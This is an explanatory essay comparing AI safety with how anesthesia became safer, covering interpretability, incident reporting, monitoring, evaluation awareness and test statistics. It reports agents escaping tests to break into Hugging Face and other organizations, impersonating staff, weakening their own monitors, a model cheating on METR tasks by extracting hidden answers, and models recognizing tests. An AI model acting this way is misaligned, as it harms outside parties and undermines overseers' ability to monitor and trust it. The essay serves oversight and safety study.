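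Ratti and Zuchowski think London's comparison is a useful source of ideas. Drugs and AI models can both be opaque and work without a supporting theory, but neither property makes them reliable. Clinical trials manage the resulting uncertainty for drugs, so something similar is worth trying for AI.

The safety record of opaque anesthetics is not enough to predict that opaque AI will become safe, because anesthetics were opaque both when they were deadly and when they were fairly safe. Chloroform was at least as opaque in 1848 as desflurane is now, and it was far more dangerous. A sound prediction would have to rely on whatever allowed anesthetists to reduce deaths, such as early warning signs and time to respond, and show that AI shares it.

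As a source of ideas, the analogy gives AI developers reason to try methods like those that helped anesthetists. They could study near misses, look for measurable signs of danger, and require basic precautions. They would then have to test whether each method reduces harm in AI, since the analogy doesn't guarantee that it will.

Ratti and Zuchowski base their own plan on the idea that a drug is useful only with information about how to use it. They propose that developers assemble similar information, which they call a learning ensemble, for each AI system. The table applies their three categories to an anesthetic gas and a tool that reads chest X-rays.

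| Information needed | Anesthetic gas | X-ray tool |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions in which it works | The patient's age and temperature, and other drugs given | The hospitals, scanners and patients that supplied the training images |
| Measured performance | Share of patients who lie still at each concentration | Error rates, overall and for different groups of patients |
| Purpose | Preventing movement, which does not prove unconsciousness | Drawing a radiologist's attention to an image, or making the diagnosis |

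This information can prevent mistakes without explaining the system. Ratti and Zuchowski describe tools for detecting COVID-19 that had learned to rely on differences in how images were taken instead of signs of disease. Training on images from more hospitals, with a clear record of their sources, would have made this less likely.

They go too far in calling transparency "redundant." Their own plan includes software that shows which parts of an image influenced a model's answer, because this limited kind of transparency can reveal that the model relied on something irrelevant. Their examples support the weaker claim that developers can manage some risks without understanding the whole model.

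### Is this ignorance unprecedented?

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called people's ignorance of how their AI systems work "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology." If he meant that people had never before relied on something they could not explain, anesthesia is a clear counterexample.

His claim is easier to defend if it is only about machines. Anesthetists don't understand how their drugs cause unconsciousness largely because they don't understand the brain, which nobody designed, whereas AI engineers can't explain a system they built themselves. Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth* accepts Amodei's statement as a description of the connections between artificial neurons, but objects to treating everything about the models as mysterious. Researchers know in general terms that a model responds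 to text by generating similar text.

Amodei's practical argument doesn't depend on whether the ignorance is unprecedented. He worries that a model could learn to deceive people, which would make its behavior unreliable evidence. He compares relying on that behavior to asking people whether they are terrorists. He wanted the equivalent of an MRI scan that could find such problems inside a model, and he bet that researchers would have one within five to ten years. In one experiment, a team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools.

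Awareness during surgery gives his argument some support, because a paralyzed patient can be conscious without showing it, and a gas alarm won't go off if the patient is conscious at a normal dose.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott replied to Amodei the following month in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to trace a model's behavior to particular neurons and the circuits they form. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that this is the wrong level of detail, just as following every molecule in the atmosphere would be for meteorologists. A large model's weights take up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp would have to leave out the unusual cases where many of the risks arise.

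Hendrycks and Hiscott also think interpretability research has a poor record. One technique highlights the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a model, but a 2020 study found that the results hardly changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random values. Google DeepMind gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, which are meant to separate a model's internal activity into recognizable concepts, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons, and they think safety can improve without a mechanistic explanation.

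The history of anesthesia supports that last claim, since most of the fall in deaths came before researchers had shown which receptors matter. Detailed knowledge can also leave the larger question open, as with xenon and ketamine, which share a target but affect the brain differently. But measurements of broad patterns can mislead. The bispectral index, for example, can fall to a level that suggests unconsciousness in someone who is paralyzed but fully awake. A summary of an AI model's internal activity could likewise seem reliable until someone tested it in unfamiliar conditions.

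Anesthesia also suggests that understanding part of a mechanism can be useful. Partial knowledge of how malignant hyperthermia injures patients gave Harrison good reason to test dantrolene. The interpretability researcher Been Kim makes a similar point in Quanta Magazine's *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think* (2019). She doesn't fully understand how a chainsaw works, but she would use one because the manual explains how to avoid cutting herself.

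Testing an AI model from the outside often doesn't reveal what caused a failure or how to fix it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the example of a tester who gets past a model's safeguard by threatening to delete the model. The tester has found a weakness but doesn't know which part of the model is responsible or how to repair it. By contrast, an anesthetist who sees a flat carbon dioxide trace after intubation usually knows to suspect the tube and how to respond. Anesthetists could manage without a theory of unconsciousness partly because they understood a lot about what was killing their patients.

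## Which of these practices does AI already have?

AI has counterparts to most of the practices that made anesthesia safer, but many are new and few are required. The argument for them still relies largely on experience in other industries. Several of these practices began in 2026, after AI agents broke into other organizations' computers during tests. An agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it act, for example by browsing the web or running programs, so it can work through a long task with little supervision.

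The table shows the position in late 2026.

| Practice in anesthesia | Nearest counterpart in AI | Compulsory? | Evidence that it reduces harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident investigation | Reports by developers and outside researchers | Mostly voluntary | Finds specific faults; effect on later accidents unknown |
| Critical incident reports | Reports to governments; public databases | In some places, for some incidents | Encouraging results in other industries |
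| Monitoring standards | Ten practices published by US agencies | No | Too new to judge |
| Continuous monitoring | Records and automatic checks of what agents do | Recommended in the US | Has missed some incidents for weeks |
| Indexed gas connectors | Limits on what a test agent can reach | Recommended in the US | Good reason to think they block some known failures |
| Machine checks and simulators | Risk assessments and emergency drills | Recommended in the US | Plausible |

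### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI got out of a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded four days later that its agents had probably carried it out.

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own findings the same day. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR's investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored.

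OpenAI could act on these findings, although nobody had explained how the models' weights produced the behavior. If isolated agents can exchange messages, engineers can look for the channel and close it. Cooper's interviews were similarly useful because they uncovered the circumstances behind an error. OpenAI also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

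GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, says the inquiries produced concrete lessons. But they were voluntary, and their limited scope left important questions unanswered. Kara recommends compulsory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. American aviation already has such an investigator in the National Transportation Safety Board, which has no power to regulate the companies it investigates.

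An AI investigator would need good records, because a model can respond differently to the same situation, so rerunning it may not reproduce the accident. Participants in a government workshop raised this problem in May 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Kara wants the law to specify which data developers must keep.

Anthropic disclosed a different kind of accident on 30 July. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had broken into three outside organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a December 2026 opinion article by a security company executive, attributes the misconfiguration to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which left the test machines connected to the live internet while the models' instructions described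 an offline simulation. The mistake resembles crossed gas pipes behind an operating room wall.

Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after the Hugging Face incident, developers quickly found similar cases that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. According to the TechRadar article, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta made roughly 30 disclosures between July and October, about half of which involved an outside party. A review like the one that compared 14 cardiac arrests during spinal anesthesia could look for patterns across these cases.

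### Designing a reporting system

A reporting system can help people learn from failures or hold someone responsible for them. Wei and Heim (2026) examined nine industries in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* and found that few systems try to do both. If a regulator can fine a company for what it reports, the company has a reason to report as little as possible.

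Wei and Heim describe a system by seven features:

- its purpose;
- who sends and who receives the reports;
- whether it covers safety, security or violations of people's rights;
- how close to causing harm an event must come;
- whether reporting is compulsory;
- who can learn the reporter's identity;
- what the recipient does with the report.

A reporting system's purpose affects most of the other choices in its design. Systems meant for learning tend to be voluntary and to protect reporters from punishment, while those meant for accountability usually require companies to report serious harm to a regulator. Wei and Heim suggest that a government wanting both may need more than one system.

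The best-known system for learning from safety reports is in American aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has NASA run it because NASA doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and with some exceptions the FAA can't use them to punish anyone. The system has received over two million reports since 1975. A similar system for railroads, also run by NASA, attracted only 23 of 800 companies.

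Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would cooperate as readily as airlines do. The developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Labor unions help run some of the aviation programs, but the AI industry has almost no unions. A general-purpose model can also cause harm in many industries, so the people who notice a problem may have no connection with the model's developer.

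*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting with a narrow legal duty to report severe events, to keep minor complaints from overwhelming officials. Users and businesses could report lesser harms voluntarily. Developers that reported promptly and honestly would get some legal protection, unless they had committed willful negligence or misconduct. Reports about medical devices would go through the existing system for those devices. Legislators would let agencies revise the list of reportable events as the agencies learned more, without a new law.

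But most useful incidents may fall outside the legal duty. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1 percent of reported incidents caused major harm, 18 percent caused minor or temporary harm, and 82 percent caused none. A duty limited to major harm would have missed more than 99 percent of these incidents. Gailmard and colleagues rely on voluntary reports to cover the rest, while Kara would make reporting near misses compulsory. Cooper's work supports collecting reports of near misses in some way, but it doesn't show that a legal duty would produce candid ones.

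Some evidence suggests that compulsory reporting reduces harm. Wei and Heim cite Kesari's study of American states that made companies report data breaches to the state attorney general. Consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1 percent on average, perhaps because companies became more careful. The wording of the laws also mattered. Where states exempted encrypted data, companies didn't report thefts even if the thief had also taken the key.

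### Which reporting schemes operate now?

By November 2025, China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting requirements for general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim. These requirements vary. For example, China requires companies to report illegal content, while California requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain safety and security incidents.

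The Hugging Face incident exposed gaps in these laws. California officials said the incident didn't meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but Kara points out that the European rules don't require an independent investigation or require developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

The United States has no federal law requiring AI developers to report safety incidents, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. In October 2026 a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, although it is not a regulator. It then put a defense official in charge of designing a reporting process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

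Even a federal law can take years to have an effect. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring companies in critical industries to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours. Gailmard and colleagues treat it as a model for AI, but the government was still working on the final rule when Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* appeared.

Australia is considering stronger requirements after an OpenAI agent gained access to a government health data portal in June 2026. OpenAI learned of the access in August but didn't tell the government until mid-September, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, including one to consider compulsory reporting within a set time. It also proposed a regulator that could impose large penalties and enforce a duty to allow independent evaluation of models,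 according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. *Inteligența artificială a accesat fără autorizație un sistem guvernamental* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Australian parliament they supported compulsory reporting.

Volunteers also run public databases. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) described the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 2,000 reports of harms that had already happened but left out near misses. Wei and Heim add that most of the database's top contributors come from civil society rather than AI companies, and that such databases often lack the details needed to learn from a case.

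### Insurers and lawsuits

In anesthesia, insurers had detailed files on injuries and a financial reason to let doctors study them. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) gives older examples of insurers improving safety. Shipping insurers funded Lloyd's Register because they needed to know which ships were likely to sink. In 1894 fire insurers funded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical devices, decades before the government wrote such tests into workplace law.

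Nuclear power may be a closer comparison for the most serious AI risks, because an accident could cost more than any company can pay. American law caps a nuclear operator's liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry, although the cap does not limit the damage an accident can do. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that nuclear operators can get insurance more easily, and face less liability, if they document their safety practices well. The paper suggests that liability caps could likewise encourage AI developers to adopt rigorous standards.

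Insurance claims would probably be most useful for AI failures that are fairly common and cause measurable losses. Wei and Heim mention an AI system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code, which could plausibly lead to a claim. Other incidents wouldn't appear in insurers' files. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model meant to fill in a practice copy of a government form had found the real form online and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the State Department processed. This near miss is valuable to anyone designing tests, but it caused little loss that anyone could claim for.

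Fear of lawsuits can also discourage companies from writing candid reports. Hoefer notes that a report recording what engineers knew and which safeguards failed is useful to other developers, but also to anyone suing the company. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. Kara proposes trying out legal protection for developers that report early and honestly.

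The Closed Claims Project reduced this problem by studying only finished claims and removing the names. That meant waiting about five years after the injury. An AI developer would probably have replaced the model several times by then. If insurers pooled AI claims, researchers could still find recurring mistakes in how people use or supervise models, but incident reports would give better warning of problems with a new model.

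### Minimum standards and outside checks

On 16 October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The document sets out ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test advanced agents, covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

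Some of the advice would physically or technically prevent an accident, as the pins on a gas cylinder do. Operators should give an agent access only to what its task requires, discard test machines after one use, and allow connections only to approved addresses. Other advice resembles the check of an anesthesia machine, such as confirming that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting an agent after an incident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* also lists emergency drills and a structured risk assessment before each training run or test.

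Like the Harvard monitoring standards, these federal practices followed a series of accidents and don't depend on a theory of why the system behaves as it does. But Harvard's rules were compulsory and often specific. One required blood pressure measurements at least every five minutes. The federal practices are advisory, and one is to start a training run only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk, so two companies could follow it and accept very different risks.

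Voluntary standards can still matter in court. Kierans and colleagues point out that American judges can find a company negligent for falling short of reasonable practice, even if its competitors do too. In a 1932 case, a tugboat's owners were liable for not having a working radio receiver, although tugboats commonly went without one. A court could similarly use the federal practices to judge whether a company was negligent.

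In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with the White House that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Delo reports that the accord neither requires companies to notify regulators of safety problems nor sets deadlines for reporting them. The federal practices also advise developers to have outside auditors assess their controls, monitoring and methods of detecting incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

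The US government has limited means to check developers' claims. Delo puts the annual budget of the main US center for testing AI at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

Outside testers can cause accidents too. In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, a company that evaluates AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. According to Neely, the agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research organization, for test answers that didn't exist, and impersonated its staff. Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, but they twice got back to the real one.

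Both organizations published accounts of what had gone wrong, though no regulator required them to. Epoch then proposed that evaluators obtain informed consent before a test, actively monitor it and report fully afterwards. Neely thinks publicity disciplined the two organizations better than a law had. As he admits, two reports are weak evidence, and both organizations had reputations to protect. Publicity also works only when someone notices the incident.

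### Watching what agents do

Developers can monitor an agent at four levels. They can read what the model writes, including the reasoning that many models produce before they act, although that reasoning may not reveal everything that influenced the action. They can also record the instructions that the surrounding software carries out, and watch the computer and its network connections. The federal practices cover all four levels, according to the TechRadar article.

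Participants in NIST's May workshop warned that ordinary security software may miss changes in a model's behavior or an agent's unauthorized actions. They recommended recording more of the model's reasoning. The federal practices also include planting decoys that reveal when an agent has gone outside its permitted area. Operators should try to fool their own monitors before relying on them, and decide in advance what to shut down if a monitor stops working.

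The incidents disclosed so far show that monitoring can fail for a long time. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026, and nobody at the company noticed for 72 days. The visa applications were submitted in May and August, so an alarm in May might have prevented the later ones. In Australia, OpenAI notified the government 84 days after its agent's intrusion, although part of that delay came after the company had discovered the problem.

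We can't tell from these cases how often monitoring works, because a developer may have nothing to disclose if a monitor stops an agent before it reaches an outside organization. The malpractice files on esophageal intubation had the same bias. To measure how well their monitors work, developers would need to record successful interventions too, or give agents test tasks with known violations and count how many the monitors catch.

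It also matters who keeps the record. The TechRadar article reports that agents have weakened their own monitors, and recommends relying on logs kept by the systems an agent contacts. The author's company sells security services, but the advice is sensible, because a log is better evidence if the agent cannot change it.

### Why the incidents can't yet be turned into a rate

Anesthesia researchers could compare death rates across decades by dividing deaths by the number of anesthetics given, but AI researchers would first have to agree on what counts as an incident. The federal practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the operator's limits or oversight. The definition includes cases that affect nobody outside the company but excludes those in which an outsider tricked the agent into misbehaving.

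That definition could help researchers count one kind of failure consistently, but it doesn't measure how much harm each failure causes. A false police tip and a break-in at another company could each count as one incident. Anesthesia researchers could count deaths, which were an unambiguous outcome. AI would need several measures, since lost money, exposed private data and injuries are hard to compare on one scale.

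Many incidents may also go unreported. The TechRadar article counts more than 80, while developers disclosed roughly 30 between July and October. Even if the article's list is complete, the disclosures would cover less than 38 percent of the cases. By contrast, Wei and Heim cite an estimate that aviation authorities record 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. At least ten other reporting systems supplement the main one in aviation, so if one person fails to report an event, someone else may still report it.

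Gailmard and colleagues warn that incident reports can't show how large a risk is without figures on how much people use the systems. If incidents rise from 10 to 30 a year while the number of tasks given to agents grows from 1 million to 10 million, the rate falls from 10 per million tasks to 3. But if the number of tasks only doubles instead, the rate rises to 15 per million. Developers would also need to report how long the tasks take, because an agent that works for a week has more opportunities to go wrong than one that works for a minute.

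A shared case file would be useful even without a reliable accident rate, as it was in anesthesia. Companies would need to use a common form so that reviewers could compare their accidents. Participants in the NIST workshop recommended common reporting formats, and MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency plans to study how organizations should share evidence about incidents. Kolt and colleagues had proposed in 2024 that developers receive safety reports from others only if they contribute their own, which would give each developer a reason to join.

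A file that covered only the large developers would still miss a growing part of the problem. Matias and Zhang describe an experiment at the University of Toronto that showed freely available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Such a model can run on someone's own machine, where its developer may never see what it does. Reports of harm would then have to come from users, victims and independent researchers.

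## Where do AI systems differ from anesthetics?

Anesthesia became safer partly because doctors had early warning signs and time to respond, and because the dangers stayed much the same from one patient to the next. AI partly shares these features when the harm is ordinary and frequent, such as bad medical advice or deleted files, but shares few of them when the harm is a rare catastrophe. But developers can run experiments on an AI model that no doctor could run on a patient.

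### Is there an equivalent of low oxygen?

Many anesthetic accidents kill by depriving the brain of oxygen, so the same oximeter can warn of a loose hose, a wrong gas cylinder or a breathing tube in the esophagus. A general-purpose AI model can cause harm by giving a patient bad advice, helping a criminal or deleting a company's records, and no single measurement warns of all of these.

A language model can become more harmful without scoring much worse on standard tests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes models that researchers had adjusted to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models.

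Some AI failures have a measurable precursor. An agent can't break into another company's computers without connecting to them, so its operator can block connections to unapproved addresses without knowing why the agent attempted them. This resembles capnography and could prevent many accidents. But it doesn't help when a chatbot gives a user dangerous advice, because the operator has approved that connection.

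In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), a former ExxonMobil risk assessor describes another difficulty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the article, campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but says the article gives only its author's views. Reliability engineers distinguish evident failures, such as a flat tire on a moving car, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare. A hidden failure often comes to light only in an emergency, for example when a valve that should cut off the fuel to a furnace doesn't close.

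The engineer worries that training can turn visible failures into hidden ones. If developers reward a model for passing honesty tests, it may become honest, or it may stay dishonest in ways the tests no longer detect. Anesthesia has hidden failures too, such as awareness in a paralyzed patient, and doctors have had more trouble reducing these than the visible ones.

### When the system can recognize a test

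An oximeter on a patient's finger doesn't change how propofol acts on the brain. An AI model's behavior, however, depends on the text it receives, and that text may contain signs of a test. Researchers call a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use "evaluation awareness."

In a 2025 study, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models, found examples in which OpenAI's o3 model, in the reasoning it wrote while working, mentioned that this might be a test. Bengio and colleagues reproduce some of them. In one example, the researchers had told the model that a high score on questions about dangerous subjects could lead to the removal of some of its knowledge. In another, they had given it unrealistic tasks to see whether it would falsely mark them as complete. These examples alone don't show how often such reasoning appears or whether it changes the model's answers.

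*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, then asked each model questions such as whether someone would use the output or score it. Given a random test and a random real conversation, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rank the test as more test-like 89 percent of the time. The weakest models would do so 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best.

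A model that can recognize a test when asked may not mention it otherwise. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports figures from the UK AI Security Institute on two successive Claude models. When the institute asked them after an interaction, the older model identified tests 12.5 percent of the time and the newer one 45.5 percent. But the older model spontaneously mentioned a test in 11 percent of interactions, and the newer one in only 2.3 percent. Anyone who counted only the spontaneous mentions would have concluded that evaluation awareness was declining.

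The evidence conflicts on how much models' awareness of being tested distorts test results. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link spontaneous remarks about testing with more refusals and inflated safety scores. That link could arise because blatantly harmful requests are both easy to recognize as tests and easy to refuse. Knecht and colleagues, cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, added or removed such remarks in models' reasoning and found at most small effects on the answers. Abdelnabi and Salem instead altered models' internal activity, which changed safety-related behavior, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. Counting remarks may therefore be a poor way to judge whether a test is valid.

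METR (2026) had a different problem in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR estimates the length of the software tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that gave the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
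|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

METR considered none of these estimates robust. It found the cheating partly reassuring, because misbehavior this obvious suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious tendencies. If future models misbehaved much less visibly, METR might worry more, since the models could have learned to avoid detection. Reported anesthetic accidents can also fall without accidents becoming rarer, if staff stop reporting them, but the drug doesn't cause the underreporting. OpenAI had to approve METR's post, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

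OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published that September with GPT-6 Astra, reported that the new model's reasoning had become harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

### How many clean tests are enough?

Testing a model many times without a failure does not prove that it is safe. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* warns surgeons against assuming that an operation is safe because it has not yet gone wrong, and recommends estimating the risk with the rule of three instead.

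If each trial fails with probability *p*, the probability that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

Showing that a model fails less than once in 200,000 uses takes about 600,000 trials without a failure, just as showing that rate for deaths under anesthesia takes about 600,000 cases without a death. A hospital that gives 20,000 anesthetics a year would need 30 years to collect that many cases, while a developer running 1,000 copies of a model, each completing one task a minute, would need ten hours.

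But more trials help only if they meet three conditions. O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, specifies that the trials must be independent and the probability of failure constant. The trials must also resemble real use. For each condition, the table shows what 600,000 failure-free trials would establish if that condition were not met.

| The 600,000 trials | Trials that count | Upper bound on the failure rate |
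|---|---|---|
| Meet every condition | 600,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Cover six versions of the model, 100,000 trials each | 100,000 for the current version | About 1 in 33,000 |
| Repeat 600 situations 1,000 times each, with small variations | About 5,900 | About 1 in 2,000 |
| Include 90 percent that the model recognizes as tests, and in which it always behaves well | 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Are all recognizable as tests | Perhaps none | No useful bound |

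The second row is based on the assumption that results from older versions provide no evidence about the current one. In the third row, a model that handles a situation correctly once will probably do so again, so repeating the trial adds little evidence. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of trials per situation and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With *m* = 1,000 and *ρ* = 0.1, the divisor is about 101. The hardest problem to correct for is that models may recognize tests, because nobody knows exactly which trials to discard.

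*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that researchers should ask how thoroughly anyone looked for harm. In the Danish oximetry trial, staff without oximeters probably missed about 19 of every 20 cases of low oxygen. If a developer's reviewers missed failures at the same rate, 600,000 trials with no detected failures would show only that the model fails less than once in 10,000 uses.

An overall result can also hide a higher failure rate in a subgroup. For example, a safeguard that works in English may fail in a language that is rare in the training data. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, notes that the rule of three applies to subgroups as well. If only 6,000 of the 600,000 trials are in Swahili, the bound for Swahili speakers is 1 in 2,000.

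Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that researchers should combine a record of no failures with what they already know. If experience with an earlier model counted as 300,000 trials, a developer could reach the same bound with only 300,000 new ones. Counting that experience seems reasonable after a minor update, but a model with new abilities may also have new ways to fail, which would make the old record weaker evidence.

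### A product that changes every few months

Halothane came into use in 1956, and anesthetists were still using it 25 years later, so what they learned about its dangers in one decade remained useful in the next. By contrast, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about ten weeks after METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Bengio and colleagues, the abilities of the best models improve significantly from month to month, while major laws typically take years to write and put into effect. An accident study as slow as the Closed Claims Project would mostly describe models that few people still used.

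Developers can offset some of this by repeating old tests. OpenAI checked whether methods that had defeated its safeguards in earlier rounds of testing still worked on Astra. Doctors can't ethically test a new anesthetic on every patient who reacted badly to the old one. However, repeating old tests only shows whether known problems have returned, so a new model also needs new tests.

### Can a failure spread, and can anyone undo it?

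A fault in an AI model is present in every copy, so the same input can cause the same failure wherever people use the model, whereas an anesthetist who swaps two syringes harms one patient. Bengio and colleagues point out that products in healthcare, finance and education rely on a small number of models, and that models developed separately may share weaknesses.

Suppose people use a model 10 million times a day and it fails, on average, once in 200,000 uses. If the failures are independent, about 50 will occur each day, and a reporting system should soon find some of them. If they all depend on the same unusual trigger, there could be none for 99 days and 5,000 on the hundredth. The average rate would be the same, but nobody would have had a chance to learn from the first few cases before the rest occurred.

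Anesthesia can have shared failures too, since crossed gas pipes in a hospital wall can endanger patients in several operating rooms. In AI's favor, corrections can spread as quickly as faults. A company can replace a model on its own servers within hours, whereas hospitals took years to adopt new machines and monitors. But the company can't recall copies that people have downloaded, and a sudden replacement can disrupt businesses that depend on the model.

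AI also has an advantage when something starts to go wrong. An anesthetized patient needs oxygen throughout an emergency, but an operator can often pause an AI agent without hurting anyone. The operator can also require the agent to wait for approval before it deletes files or sends money. Pausing works only if someone notices the problem in time, and developers overlooked some of the 2026 incidents for weeks. Operators can restore deleted medical records from a backup, but they can't undo the loss of privacy if the records become public.

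The extreme case is loss of control, in which people can't regain control of an AI system or can do so only by making enormous sacrifices. In February 2026, five months before the attack on Hugging Face, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the abilities this would require, although those abilities were improving.

### What developers can do that doctors can't

Optimists have a strong case that AI should be easier to make safe than anesthesia was. A developer can test a thousand copies of a model from the same starting state while changing one detail, whereas a doctor can't repeat an anesthetic that way on a patient. The developer can also record everything the copies do and return to the moment before an accident to try a different safeguard. If the model's responses vary, the developer can repeat the experiment and count how often the accident happens. None of these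 experiments needs to endanger anyone if the setting is properly isolated.

Developers can therefore run experiments that are impossible in medicine. A trial to show that oximeters halve a death rate of 1 in 10,000 would need about 940,000 patients, but a developer could run that many simulated tasks. To show that a new safeguard halves a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the same formula gives about 47,000 tasks with the safeguard and 47,000 without it. OpenAI already reports a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks, over twice the number of patients in the Danish trial. Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol did. OpenAI ran this comparison on its own models, but an outside group with enough access could repeat it.

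Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity while it runs. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple statistical classifier that used this activity to distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts, and it performed better than chance on all six models studied. Other researchers have weakened the internal signals associated with a model's awareness that it is being tested and observed how its behavior changed. A developer could use this method to check whether a model then behaves worse. Anesthetists have no comparable method for a paralyzed patient who may be awake.

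These methods can't yet guarantee a valid test. Outside researchers usually can't inspect the internal activity of the leading companies' models, and METR says that checking whether a model has merely learned to evade monitoring requires deep access to the developer's systems. Another approach is to build tests from real conversations, replacing the last replies with the new model's own. Li and colleagues found that differences associated with the original model remained even after they replaced the last nine messages. Better methods may come, and according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it is unclear how reliably future systems could recognize well-designed tests.

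For ordinary harms, AI developers' advantages over anesthetists probably outweigh their disadvantages. Wrong answers, deleted files and unauthorized purchases happen often enough that developers can change a safeguard and measure whether the rate falls. They may be able to improve safety faster than anesthetists did, provided they look for the failures and have a reason to fix them.

### Learning from early deaths

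Anesthesia became safer partly because doctors studied patients who had died, from Hannah Greener to the people whose hearts stopped during spinal anesthesia. Those patients faced the danger for an operation meant to help them. Bengio and colleagues note that AI often harms third parties, who may get nothing in return. That makes it harder to justify learning from accidents, even when the harm is limited. Learning this way becomes unacceptable if one accident could kill thousands of people.

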